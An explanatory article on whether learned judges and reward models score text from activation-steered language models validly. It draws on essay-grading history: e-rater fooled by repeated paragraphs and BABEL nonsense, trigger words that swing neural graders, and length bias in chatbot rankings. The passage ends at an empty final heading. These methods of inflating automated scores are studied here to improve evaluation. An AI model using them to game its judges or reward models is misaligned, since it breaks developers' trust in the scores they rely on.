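# Can learned quality judges be trusted on text from internally modified models?

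## Learned judges, modified models and what makes a score valid

A learned judge is a model that scores text for quality. Developers of language models depend on such judges because human raters are slow and expensive, while a judge can grade thousands of responses in an afternoon. Researchers who study activation steering depend on them too. Activation steering means editing a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes between taking in a prompt and choosing a word, as the model writes. The aim is usually to add or suppress a topic, tone or behaviour. But most of the evidence on how well learned judges work comes from text that people or unedited models wrote.

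Steering can badly damage a model's text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, towards the concept "carrot". One response began "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and kept repeating itself. They had a larger model score responses from 0 to 2 for fluency, and separately for how well they expressed the concept. The carrot response scored very badly on fluency. Responses like this tend to score well on the concept, since they contain little else.

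A score of 2 for that sentence is correct if the judge is asked only whether the sentence is about carrots, but it is misleading as a measure of whether steering worked. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) has a similar case, in which the prompt tells the model Gemma-2-9B that its developers would like to change its conversational style and asks for its consent. Light steering produced a fluent, cheerful acceptance. Steering five times as strong produced degenerate text, which the judge still classed as corrigible, meaning willing to accept changes from developers.

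### Three kinds of learned judge

A reward model gives a response a single number. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual formula turns the two numbers into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model so that the responses people chose get high probabilities. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. A score of 3.1 therefore means little by itself, and the training pairs don't determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. The pairs also provide little information about kinds of text that the raters never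 saw, so if no pair contained anything like the carrot loop, its score is an extrapolation.

Fine-tuned classifiers are general language models that developers have trained further on labelled texts. Macocco and colleagues used one to sort responses into toxic and harmless. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, used two for TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. One judges whether each answer is true, the other judges whether it is informative, and the reported score is the percentage judged true multiplied by the percentage judged informative. Essay-grading programs such as e-rater are an older, related technology. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe e-rater as working from measurable stand-ins for writing quality.

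An LLM judge is a general language model with a rubric in its prompt. It can rate one response at a time, compare two, or rank a list. It doesn't have to be fitted to human ratings first, so it is easy to set up, but only testing can show whether its scores are valid. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, examined how researchers tested these judges. Early studies mostly correlated the judge's scores with human ratings from existing benchmarks, such as SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries.

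Even on that one benchmark, the fluency task varied between papers. SummEval's human raters saw five summaries at once and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, with instructions to judge the grammar and writing of individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three later papers. One gave its LLM judge a scale of 1 to 3 and its own definition of fluency, another kept the original definition but also tried a scale of 1 to 100, and the third gave no definition. Agreement figures from such papers may therefore describe different tasks, even though they look comparable.

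### How steering edits a model

The basic edit is an addition:

h' = h + αv

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one layer of the model for one token (a word or piece of a word), v is a direction in the same space, and α is the steering strength, which is zero for the unmodified model. A common way to find v is to average the activations over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't.

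An α of 10 in one paper can't be compared with an α of 0.6 in another without knowing how each paper defines α. Activations differ in size between layers and between models, so a push of a fixed size can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Xenos and colleagues therefore measured α as a fraction of the activation's length and tried values from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means a push half as long as the activation.

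Two variants are common. Sparse-autoencoder steering, one of the families tested in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), takes v from a dictionary of directions that a second network has learned by rebuilding activations from a few features at a time. The other variant removes a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as h' = h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v.

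Adding or removing a direction can change more than the intended feature. Bartoszcze and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that models store more features than their activations have dimensions. The features would then have to overlap, so an edit aimed at one would disturb others. The examples used to compute v can also make it capture something unintended. Xenos and colleagues showed this with a dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. A steering vector computed from simple averages pointed largely towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 would be the identical direction), and its steering score fell by 46%.

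### What reaches the judge

The judge receives the response and often the prompt, but not the model's activations or the value of α. If a steered model and an unsteered one write the same paragraph, the judge cannot distinguish them. An edit to the model can change a score only by changing the text, so whether the score is valid depends on how well the judge evaluates the kind of text the edited model writes.

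Modifying a model can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a judge was trained or tested on and the data it now scores. A judge's accuracy is an average over a set of texts, so it depends on which texts are in the set. Suppose a judge is off by 0.1 points on normal prose and by 2 points on looping text. If one text in a thousand loops, its average error is about 0.10, and the loops barely affect it. Strong steering might raise the share of loops to 30%, and the same judge would then have an average error of 0.67.

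Steered text is often quite ordinary, though. When Macocco and colleagues steered instruction-tuned models, most responses were indistinguishable from unsteered ones, and average fluency was close to the maximum of 2. Such text resembles what judges normally score, but any effect of steering may be smaller than the judge's own errors, or may be hidden because both sets of responses already score at the top of the scale. High fluency is also weak evidence that a steering method does little damage to the text, since these edits mostly failed to introduce the intended concept.

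Some popular automatic measures don't detect broken text. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, is a standard check on fluency in steering research. But text that repeats itself in a loop is highly predictable, so its perplexity can be low. Across 48 combinations of model and method, Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and their LLM judge's fluency scores. The correlation was 0.81 for a much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Both correlations measure agreement with a learned judge, although the researchers had checked a sample of its scores against their own ratings.

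A modified model can also produce text that reads well but is worse in other ways. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) gives an example in which steering changes the model's behaviour as intended but makes the reasoning in its answer shallower. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering for honesty lowered a model's score by 16 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The method also acted on harmless inputs that needed no correction.

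Losses of this kind are hard to find with a fluency rubric, because a judge can rate the fluency of every sentence in a steered answer correctly without detecting that the facts have got worse. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including a few baselines that used prompting or further training, and tested knowledge and mathematics with separate exams. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect, though some weak edits improved scores on tasks they weren't aimed at. A judge rating overall quality might catch the damage, provided it can work out the correct answer itself.

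### Validity belongs to a use

Educational testing has terms for these failures. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. His account covers any systematic summary of performance, including ratings of artistic products, so it extends fairly easily to ratings of machine-written text.

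The construct is the quality that a score is supposed to measure, such as writing ability or fluency. Messick names two main ways an assessment can fail to measure it. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment leaves out part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, poor readers who know the science score too low on a science test full of difficult prose, and people who already know a famous passage score too high on a reading test that uses it. He thought every assessment has both faults to some degree.

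A fluency score of 2 is still a valid measure of fluency when the steered answer has lost its facts. If a researcher reports the same score as evidence that steering did no harm, that use is invalid. The score then underrepresents the construct, because "no harm" also covers knowledge and reasoning.

Xenos and colleagues encountered construct-irrelevant variance when they wrote instructions for human raters. Raters tended to treat lists and headings as writing defects. They also gave low marks for a concept's presence when the concept appeared out of place, even though this sort of steering is designed to produce out-of-place insertions. The researchers rewrote the instructions to rule out both habits. An LLM judge may well have similar habits.

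Deciding what counts as irrelevant takes some argument, and Messick called it tricky and contentious. For example, a stray mention of a carrot in a travel itinerary is a good reason to lower the itinerary's score for helpfulness, but not for grammar.

Messick also held that whether a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings is always an open, empirical question. In steering research, the groups are steered and unsteered text. If a judge takes half a point off the fluency scores of steered responses only because their topic is odd, every comparison between the two groups is wrong by half a point, and collecting more responses won't correct the error.

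*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for LLM judges that draws on Messick, reports that the typical project stops after correlating the judge's scores with a reference measure the researchers chose. The guidelines count this correlation as only one aspect of validity. High agreement with humans should be treated with caution because, according to Attali and Burstein, an essay-grading program that looked only at length could agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other.

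### When two raters agree

Agreement statistics measure how closely two raters' scores match, and different statistics can rank the same judges differently. In this invented example, a person and two judges rate the fluency of five texts from 0 to 4.

| Text | Person | Strict judge | Loop-blind judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Letter | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Story | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summary | 2 | 1 | 2 |
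| Carrot loop | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Exact agreement is the share of texts on which two raters give the same score. Correlation measures whether their scores rise and fall together, regardless of level. The strict judge always scores one point lower than the person, so its exact agreement is zero but its correlation is 1.00. The loop-blind judge gives the same score as the person on four texts out of five, but its correlation is only 0.22.

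Weighted kappa allows for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. In its linear form, which Macocco and colleagues used, it is

κ = 1 − (average gap between the raters ÷ average gap expected by chance)

The chance gap is the average gap when every score by one rater is paired with every score by the other. A kappa (κ) of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the strict judge, the average gap is 1 and the chance gap is 1.4, so κ is 0.29. For the loop-blind judge, the gaps are 0.6 and 1.16, so κ is 0.48. A quadratic version of kappa squares the gaps, so a single large miss counts for more.

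Which judge is better depends on how its scores are used. The strict judge would rank steering methods correctly, as long as it is equally strict with all of them. But it would make a poor filter, because a rule that keeps only texts scoring 2 or more would throw out the story and the summary, both of which the person would have kept. A similar difference appeared in the study by Xenos and colleagues, where people and the LLM judge put five methods in the same overall order, but people's fluency ratings averaged 0.33 points higher on a scale of 0 to 2.

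The loop-blind judge has a more serious fault, which shows only in the carrot loop row. Without that row, the judge matches the person on every text, so exact agreement, correlation and kappa are all perfect. A test set of text from unmodified models could easily give the same result.

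## Essays written to fool the grading program e-rater

A real grading program once had much the same fault as the imaginary loop-blind judge. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, developed e-rater to score essays. Its scores agreed well with those of human readers on ordinary essays. Then ETS researchers invited people to write essays that would mislead it, and one of the most successful tricks was to repeat the same paragraphs several times.

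### How e-rater scores an essay

E-rater measures features of an essay and adds them up. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, describe a version with eleven features. Nine concern the quality of the writing, such as its organisation, vocabulary and grammatical errors. The other two compare the essay's words with those in high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same question. The formula is a weighted sum:

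score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₁x₁₁

Each x is the measured value of one feature and each b is a weight. ETS finds the weights by linear regression, choosing those that bring the totals closest to the grades people have already given a set of essays. The older version used in the 2001 challenge started from about 50 features, kept the ten or so that best predicted human grades on each question, and combined them in the same way.

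Attali and Burstein use an older term, "prox", short for approximation, for the stand-ins that e-rater measures. The intrinsic quality that a human reader judges is the "trin". For example, e-rater's measure of vocabulary rises when the words are rarer and longer, whether or not they fit the sentence. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to guessing how well read people are from the number of books in their house. The guess is usually right, but it can fail if an interior decorator bought the books for display.

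Each feature also adds to the total independently of the others, so an essay with long paragraphs, rare words and correct spelling earns points for all three even if its sentences make no sense together.

The method works well on ordinary essays. In a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, e-rater's score on a scale of 1 to 6 was within one point of a human reader's on 93% of essays, and two human readers were that close on 99%. E-rater's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with students' grades in courses that required a lot of writing, compared with 0.29 for a single human reader's scores. So e-rater was probably measuring something close to what the readers measured on these essays. But the students were trying to write well, so these results don't show how e-rater would score an essay written to fool it, such as one that repeats the same paragraph five times.

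### The 2001 challenge

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested the program on essays written to fool it. The 27 writers included undergraduate and graduate students, linguistics professors and ETS specialists in writing assessment. Each received two GRE questions and a description of e-rater's general approach, its techniques and the cue words it looked for. The researchers asked them to write two essays on each question, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain their reasoning.

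Two trained readers graded each essay using the normal GRE criteria, and the average of their grades served as the score the essay deserved. The readers knew the general purpose of the study but not what any particular writer was attempting. They agreed fairly well even on this strange material, with grades within one point of each other on 92% of the 63 essays and a correlation of 0.82. E-rater was within one point of a reader on about 65% of the essays, and its correlations with the two readers were only 0.42 and 0.37.

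The writers were much better at raising scores than at lowering them. They predicted an inflated score for 30 essays, and e-rater scored 26 of those too high. Eight of the 26 scores were too high by two points or more, and another twelve by 1 or 1.5 points. The writers tried to get an unfairly low score on 24 essays and succeeded on only 10, never by more than two points.

Repetition caused the biggest gaps. Some writers copied the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but reworded its first sentence, swapped a few key words and reordered the rest. Essays that rambled, missed the point or used faulty logic could also fool e-rater if they contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

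These success rates are slightly inflated because a gap of half a point in the predicted direction counted as a success. A gap that small is unavoidable when the two readers differ by one point and e-rater gives a whole number. Ten successes out of 24 is therefore no better than luck, but 26 out of 30 is much better, and rounding can't explain a gap of two or three points.

ETS responded with advisory flags, automatic warnings that a text is unusual and should go to a human rater. Later versions of e-rater flag essays that repeat themselves, stray from the question, copy its wording, or are too short or too long. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a further safeguard on the GRE, where ETS introduced e-rater in 2008. A person grades every essay, a second person grades it if e-rater disagrees, and only the human grades count toward the final score.

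### BABEL and the flag against it

Defenders of automated grading replied that only experts, not students, could fool these programs. Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT and a longstanding critic of the technology, tested this claim using a program that was a less capable writer than any student. He and three undergraduates built it in 2014 and called it the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language (BABEL) Generator. It takes up to three keywords and produces meaningless paragraphs full of rare words. A typical sentence is "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." The team based the design on ETS's published description of e-rater's features and needed only four weekly meetings to finish it.

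Perelman then paid to submit BABEL essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. The 38 scores listed in *BABEL Generator* average 5.3 out of 6, with sixteen 6s, eighteen 5s and four 4s. Length seems to have helped, since all four 4s went to essays under 540 words and most of the 6s to essays over 950. The site's automatic comments on top-scoring essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

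ETS researchers later ran a similar but much larger experiment. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), they generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater scored most of them 4 or 5 and flagged none of them. A 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammaticality, gave lower scores on three of the tasks and nearly the same scores on the other two.

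The researchers then used e-rater's own features to train a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, to distinguish BABEL essays from genuine student essays with similar e-rater scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held back from training. On 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged about one in 5,000. (The paper's abstract gives 76 flagged essays, but its breakdown by task adds up to 90.) Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or marked them unscorable, so the classifier almost never flagged a decent essay.

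The features that gave the BABEL essays such high scores could also identify them perfectly, because a random forest uses the features differently from a weighted sum. On e-rater's measure of vocabulary, the values for BABEL essays didn't overlap with those for student essays. A weighted sum always gives more points for rarer words, even far beyond the range that students reach, but a random forest can treat an extreme value as a sign that the essay isn't genuine.

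Perelman objected that the flag solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He had built BABEL to show that e-rater ignores meaning, and the flag doesn't change that, because the new version still scored the essays at 3, 4 or 5 before flagging them. He thought students who memorise long, rare words and pad their essays would almost certainly escape the flag.

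Cahill and colleagues partly concede this. They call BABEL an extreme case and expect that essays mixing nonsense with sensible text would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from student essays almost completely on four tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on a fifth, in which students compare two sources. Perelman's objection therefore seems right, because perfect detection of one generator's output is poor evidence that nonsense from other sources would be detected, though BABEL essays can't be used to measure how much a real student would gain.

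### Rare synonyms and generic filler

Bejar, Flor and colleagues at ETS had tried to measure that gain in 2014. According to Cahill and colleagues, the ETS team automatically replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman points out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. This result is compatible with the BABEL result, because the substitutions added only a little of what e-rater rewards, whereas BABEL essays contain little else. Together, the results don't show how much of it an essay needs before its score goes wrong.

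Shell language is generic filler that fits almost any question, such as "There are a number of arguments in favour of my stance." In another ETS report, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) classed it as a way to lengthen a response without showing the skill being tested. Memorised text may also be behind one of e-rater's largest known errors. Wendler and Bridgeman reported that the program scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did, although essays from Taiwan showed no such gap. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be partly responsible. Students at these schools memorise long passages that are grammatical and well organised but slightly off topic, which a human reader may notice but e-rater may miss.

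In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) built a detector for templates, the fill-in-the-blank essays that some people memorise for Pearson's English test. It looks for overlap between each essay and a list of known templates. In a trial on 106 essays, it raised no false alarms but found only 32 of the 55 essays that relied heavily on templates. After Pearson put the detector into use, its detection rate fell steadily as test takers switched to new templates, and recovered with each update.

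Human raters also had trouble recognising templates. When two raters sorted 4,000 essays into templated and not templated, their kappa was only 0.45. The researchers explain that a template looks like ordinary writing until a rater has seen nearly the same wording in several essays.

### Neural graders that miss damage and overreact to trivia

Newer graders learn directly from an essay's words instead of from a list of features, so they might detect more flaws. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three of them on a public set of school essays, including one that used BERT, an early language model. All three agreed well with human graders on intact essays, with quadratic kappas between 0.74 and 0.78.

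The graders were overstable, meaning their scores hardly changed when the text changed a great deal. The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to the score and deleted the words that contributed least. With one grader, removing 40% of the words changed the scores by less than 1%. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 2% to 10%, depending on the grader, and about half of the scores that changed went up. In one example, the researchers kept only 40% of an essay's words and shuffled them, and its score from one grader rose from 25 to 26 out of 30.

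*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, calls this "word-soup" scoring because the score depends on which words an essay contains, not on their order. The group also found that adding a false statement, such as that the world is flat, could raise an essay's score.

The same graders were oversensitive to a few words. When the researchers added "loyalty gratitude friendship" to the answers to one question, every score from one grader went up, on average by half of the full scale. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" to answers to a different question lowered 97% of the scores. Many of these trigger words were rare and happened to appear mostly in essays with a particular grade. The researchers found them through an automatic search that used the grader's internal gradients. On the five questions with reported figures,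 adding three words raised between 41% and 100% of scores, depending on the question.

Two experienced human raters then compared 50 altered essays of each kind with the originals. They agreed that the shuffled and cut-down essays should lose marks, and said they often couldn't understand them. For essays with a few odd words added, they recommended only a small reduction.

BABEL relies heavily on obscure words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" to raise its essays' scores, but these words lowered the scores from these graders. So a judge's weaknesses depend partly on how its developers built and trained it.

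Singla and colleagues also built detectors. One used the language model GPT-2 to measure each essay's perplexity and flagged values unusual for a normal essay. On three representative questions, it caught every BABEL essay and at least 98% of shuffled essays, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal ones. It caught only 80% to 83% of essays in which the researchers had replaced some words with similar ones. Those essays read more like normal prose, although the substitutions often changed their meaning.

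### A 2026 test of LLM-based scoring

Large language models can follow an argument, which e-rater could not. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tried several of the earlier tricks on a scoring system that uses GPT-5-series models. The models identify features of a good answer, and a regression then weights those features, so the last step resembles e-rater's. The test describes a situation, such as two friends clashing over how to run a group project, and asks students what the people involved should do. Its scores, from 1 to 5, are meant to measure skills such as collaboration, not writing ability.

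The researchers altered 545 answers and compared the system's scores for the altered versions with its scores for the originals. In the table, d is the change in the average score, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Change to the answer | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Added sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 | −0.01 |
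| Added sentence restating the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Added stock phrase about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Simpler wording (US grade 3 reading level) | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| More complex wording (grade 13) | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
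| Answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repetition, which had worked well against e-rater, slightly lowered the GPT-5 system's scores. Empty padding had no measurable effect, and the stock phrase helped only a little. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which copying a response raised its score from another neural grader by 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6, so the GPT-5 system's newer technology alone doesn't explain why repetition failed.

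Off-topic answers lost a lot of marks, but many still scored above the minimum. Of the answers written for a question about a different skill, 35% received the lowest possible score, compared with only 13% of those written for another question about the same skill. This is partly why Walsh and Ivan still see value in flags for unusual responses.

Spelling errors in 30% of an answer's characters make it barely legible to a person, yet they lowered the average score by only 0.13 points. Ignoring these errors is a strength in a test of collaboration, where spelling is irrelevant, but it would be a serious fault in a judge of fluency. An LLM that can work out what a garbled sentence was supposed to say might reward the intended meaning and overlook the garbling.

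The results are encouraging but narrow. They come from one system and from answers that averaged 54 words, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. The researchers also compared the system's own scores before and after each change, without new human grades, so they measured how much the scores moved, which may differ from how much they should have moved.

### From cheating to steering

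Editing a model's activations can accidentally produce some of the features of essays written to fool e-rater. Strong steering can make a model repeat itself, as in the carrot loop, which resembles the copied paragraphs of 2001. Steering towards a topic can fill a response with topic words, and e-rater rewarded relevant vocabulary even in essays that missed the point. A steering vector that added the same stock phrase to every response would produce something like shell language. A judge that scores one response at a time could not detect this repetition, just as Pearson's raters couldn't recognise a template on first reading.

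In all these cases, the text has a feature that usually accompanies good writing, but the writing isn't good. The feature affects the score in the same way whether it comes from a student or from an edit to a model. As with the loop-blind judge, good agreement on normal text did not reveal this problem.

The amount of change matters too. Replacing a few words left most e-rater scores unchanged, while essays made entirely of rare words got top marks. Similarly, a judge that fails on heavily steered text might still be accurate on lightly steered text.

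The analogy is a weak guide to how often judges will overrate steered text, and the 26 successes out of 30 can't be used as an estimate. The writers in 2001 had read a description of e-rater, BABEL's designers worked from its published features, and the search for trigger words had access to the grader's internals. Steering isn't aimed at the judge, so it is unlikely to produce a phrase like "loyalty gratitude friendship". The risk is greater if researchers try many vectors and strengths and keep whichever setting the judge scores highest, because they are then selecting for high scores and may choose settings whose text the judge overrates.

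Essay grading is also a less useful guide to scores that are too low. Cheats have no reason to make changes that lower their scores, and the writers who deliberately tried to get low scores in 2001 mostly failed. An edit to a model can shift a score in either direction. For example, it might leave an answer correct but so oddly worded that a judge marks it down too far.

Pearson found that test takers adapt to a flag once they know about it. A steered model doesn't adapt, so a flag that catches loops should keep catching them. But a new steering vector could cause a different kind of damage that the flag wasn't designed to catch.

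## Length mistaken for quality, in essay grades and in chatbot rankings

Most of the BABEL essays that got top marks from e-rater were over 950 words long. People and learned judges often give longer texts higher scores, and length is easy to change by padding an essay or steering a model. But it is hard to tell whether a judge overrates long texts or the longer texts are better.

### Essays written against the clock

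Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* draws on data from the College Board, which runs the SAT, and from his own writing tests at MIT. When students had 25 minutes, length accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores (which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.63 to 0.77). With an hour the share was about 20%, and with 72 hours it was 10% or less. Perelman argues that when students must write at once on a topic they may hardly have considered, their essays differ mainly in how many words they manage. The figures come from different tests and students, though, so time may not explain the whole decline.

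E-rater measures an essay's organisation by the number of parts it finds, such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion, and its development by the average number of words in each part. Multiplying these two features gives roughly the length of the essay. According to Perelman, two ETS researchers found in 2008 that length could replace both features.

ETS had already studied the problem with essays from TOEFL, its test of English for non-native speakers. *Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004) found that an early version of e-rater explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length alone could predict. A later version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the range and complexity of vocabulary. The later version therefore does more than count words, but it might still give length too much weight.

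### Better writers may also write more

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. Someone with better English and more to say can write more in half an hour, so even a fair grader's scores would rise with length.

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,389 English essays that students in Germany and Switzerland wrote in 30 minutes. Students with better English tended to write more (correlation 0.36). English proficiency and background variables explained 38% of the variation in expert scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. So the experts gave longer essays higher scores even when the writers had similar English. This could be bias, or the longer essays could have had better arguments, which the proficiency measures didn't cover.

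The researchers then selected 45 essays so that short, medium and long ones had the same expert scores, and asked 84 trainee teachers to rate them from 0 to 5. The short essays averaged 3.11 and the long ones 2.70. Among the weakest essays the gap was wider, with short ones averaging 2.33 and long ones 1.49. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it more likely that the trainees undervalued length than that the experts overrated long essays. If the experts did overrate them, a long essay would be worse than a short one with the same expert score, and the trainees would be right to mark it lower. Either way, human scores may contain the same bias that researchers hope to find by comparing a judge with people.

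The link between length and scores also depends on what is being judged. In an earlier study of primary-school writing that they describe, length correlated at 0.62 with overall quality but only 0.09 with grammar and spelling. We should therefore be more suspicious of a grammar judge whose scores rise steeply with length than of a judge of overall quality whose scores do the same.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared scores from human raters and LLM judges on three essay collections. The table gives the correlation between essay length and score for the human raters and for Llama-3.1-70B, the LLM judge that agreed most closely with them.

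| Essays | Human scores | Llama-3.1-70B scores |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (US school students, one overall score) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (learners of English, three traits) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (learners of English, six traits) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, the judge's scores followed length much less closely than the human scores did. Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge kept closer to the rubric. But noise could produce the same result, because random errors weaken a score's correlation with everything, including length. The judge's quadratic kappa with human raters was at best 0.60 on these essays, so its scores probably contained considerable noise. Noise in the judge's scores can't explain the ELLIPSE result, where the judge followed length more closely than people did.

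The researchers conclude that strictness distorted the scores more than length did. On ELLIPSE, with the shorter of two prompts, the judge scored grammar about one point lower than people did on a scale of 1 to 5, but cohesion only 0.12 points lower. They tested only open-weight models, without training them on the essays, so other judges may behave differently. A judge that is equally harsh on steered and unsteered answers can still compare them correctly, like the strict judge in the earlier fluency example. But a preference for length distorts the comparison if steering changes the length.

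### AlpacaEval and its correction

Chatbot rankings provided a more direct test, because researchers could ask the same model for longer or shorter answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark has 805 instructions. For each one, an LLM judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) varied how much detail they requested from the benchmark's baseline model, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. Its win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. The win rate fell to 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers that still included all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. Some of this difference may be deserved, since a detailed answer can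 be more useful, but it also meant that developers could move their models up the ranking by making them wordier.

The researchers' correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = σ(m + φ·tanh(d/s) + i)

Here σ is the same function as in the formula for reward models, m is the tested model's general advantage and i adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences and φ is the weight on length. Extra words bring less and less benefit because tanh levels off as d grows. It is 0.76 when d equals s and only 0.96 when d is twice s.

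Setting d to zero removes the length term, and averaging the remaining probabilities over the instructions gives the corrected win rate. If m and i are both zero, φ is 0.8 and every answer is longer than the baseline's by s, the model would win about 65% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

For the GPT-4 Turbo model, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9%–64.3% to 41.9%–51.6%. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement was fairly weak (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues note that Arena users may have biases of their own.

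### Newer judges don't all favour length

The judge and models in that experiment are long out of date. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five more recent judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length. An unbiased judge should have called these pairs ties. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was cut short. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that didn't generally prefer longer answers could recognise when an answer was missing something.

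*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no effect of length in 21 judges, including several models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. It was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although these two had the strongest preferences for length in Soumik's test.

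Soumik tried to keep the content the same, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers that also differed in quality. If the longer answers tended to be worse in other ways, a preference for length might not show up in Norman and colleagues' correlation. Soumik's test isolates length better, but it used only 50 pairs.

Longer answers still get higher scores in some recent evaluations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a November 2026 study of medical answers, compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge and found that doubling the length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. The answers also differed in content, so the longer ones may have earned some of the extra marks.

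Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a choice between correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems. The correct answers came in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a verbose one, averaging 477. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A length correction that suits one judge could therefore make another judge's bias worse.

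### Reward models trained on noise

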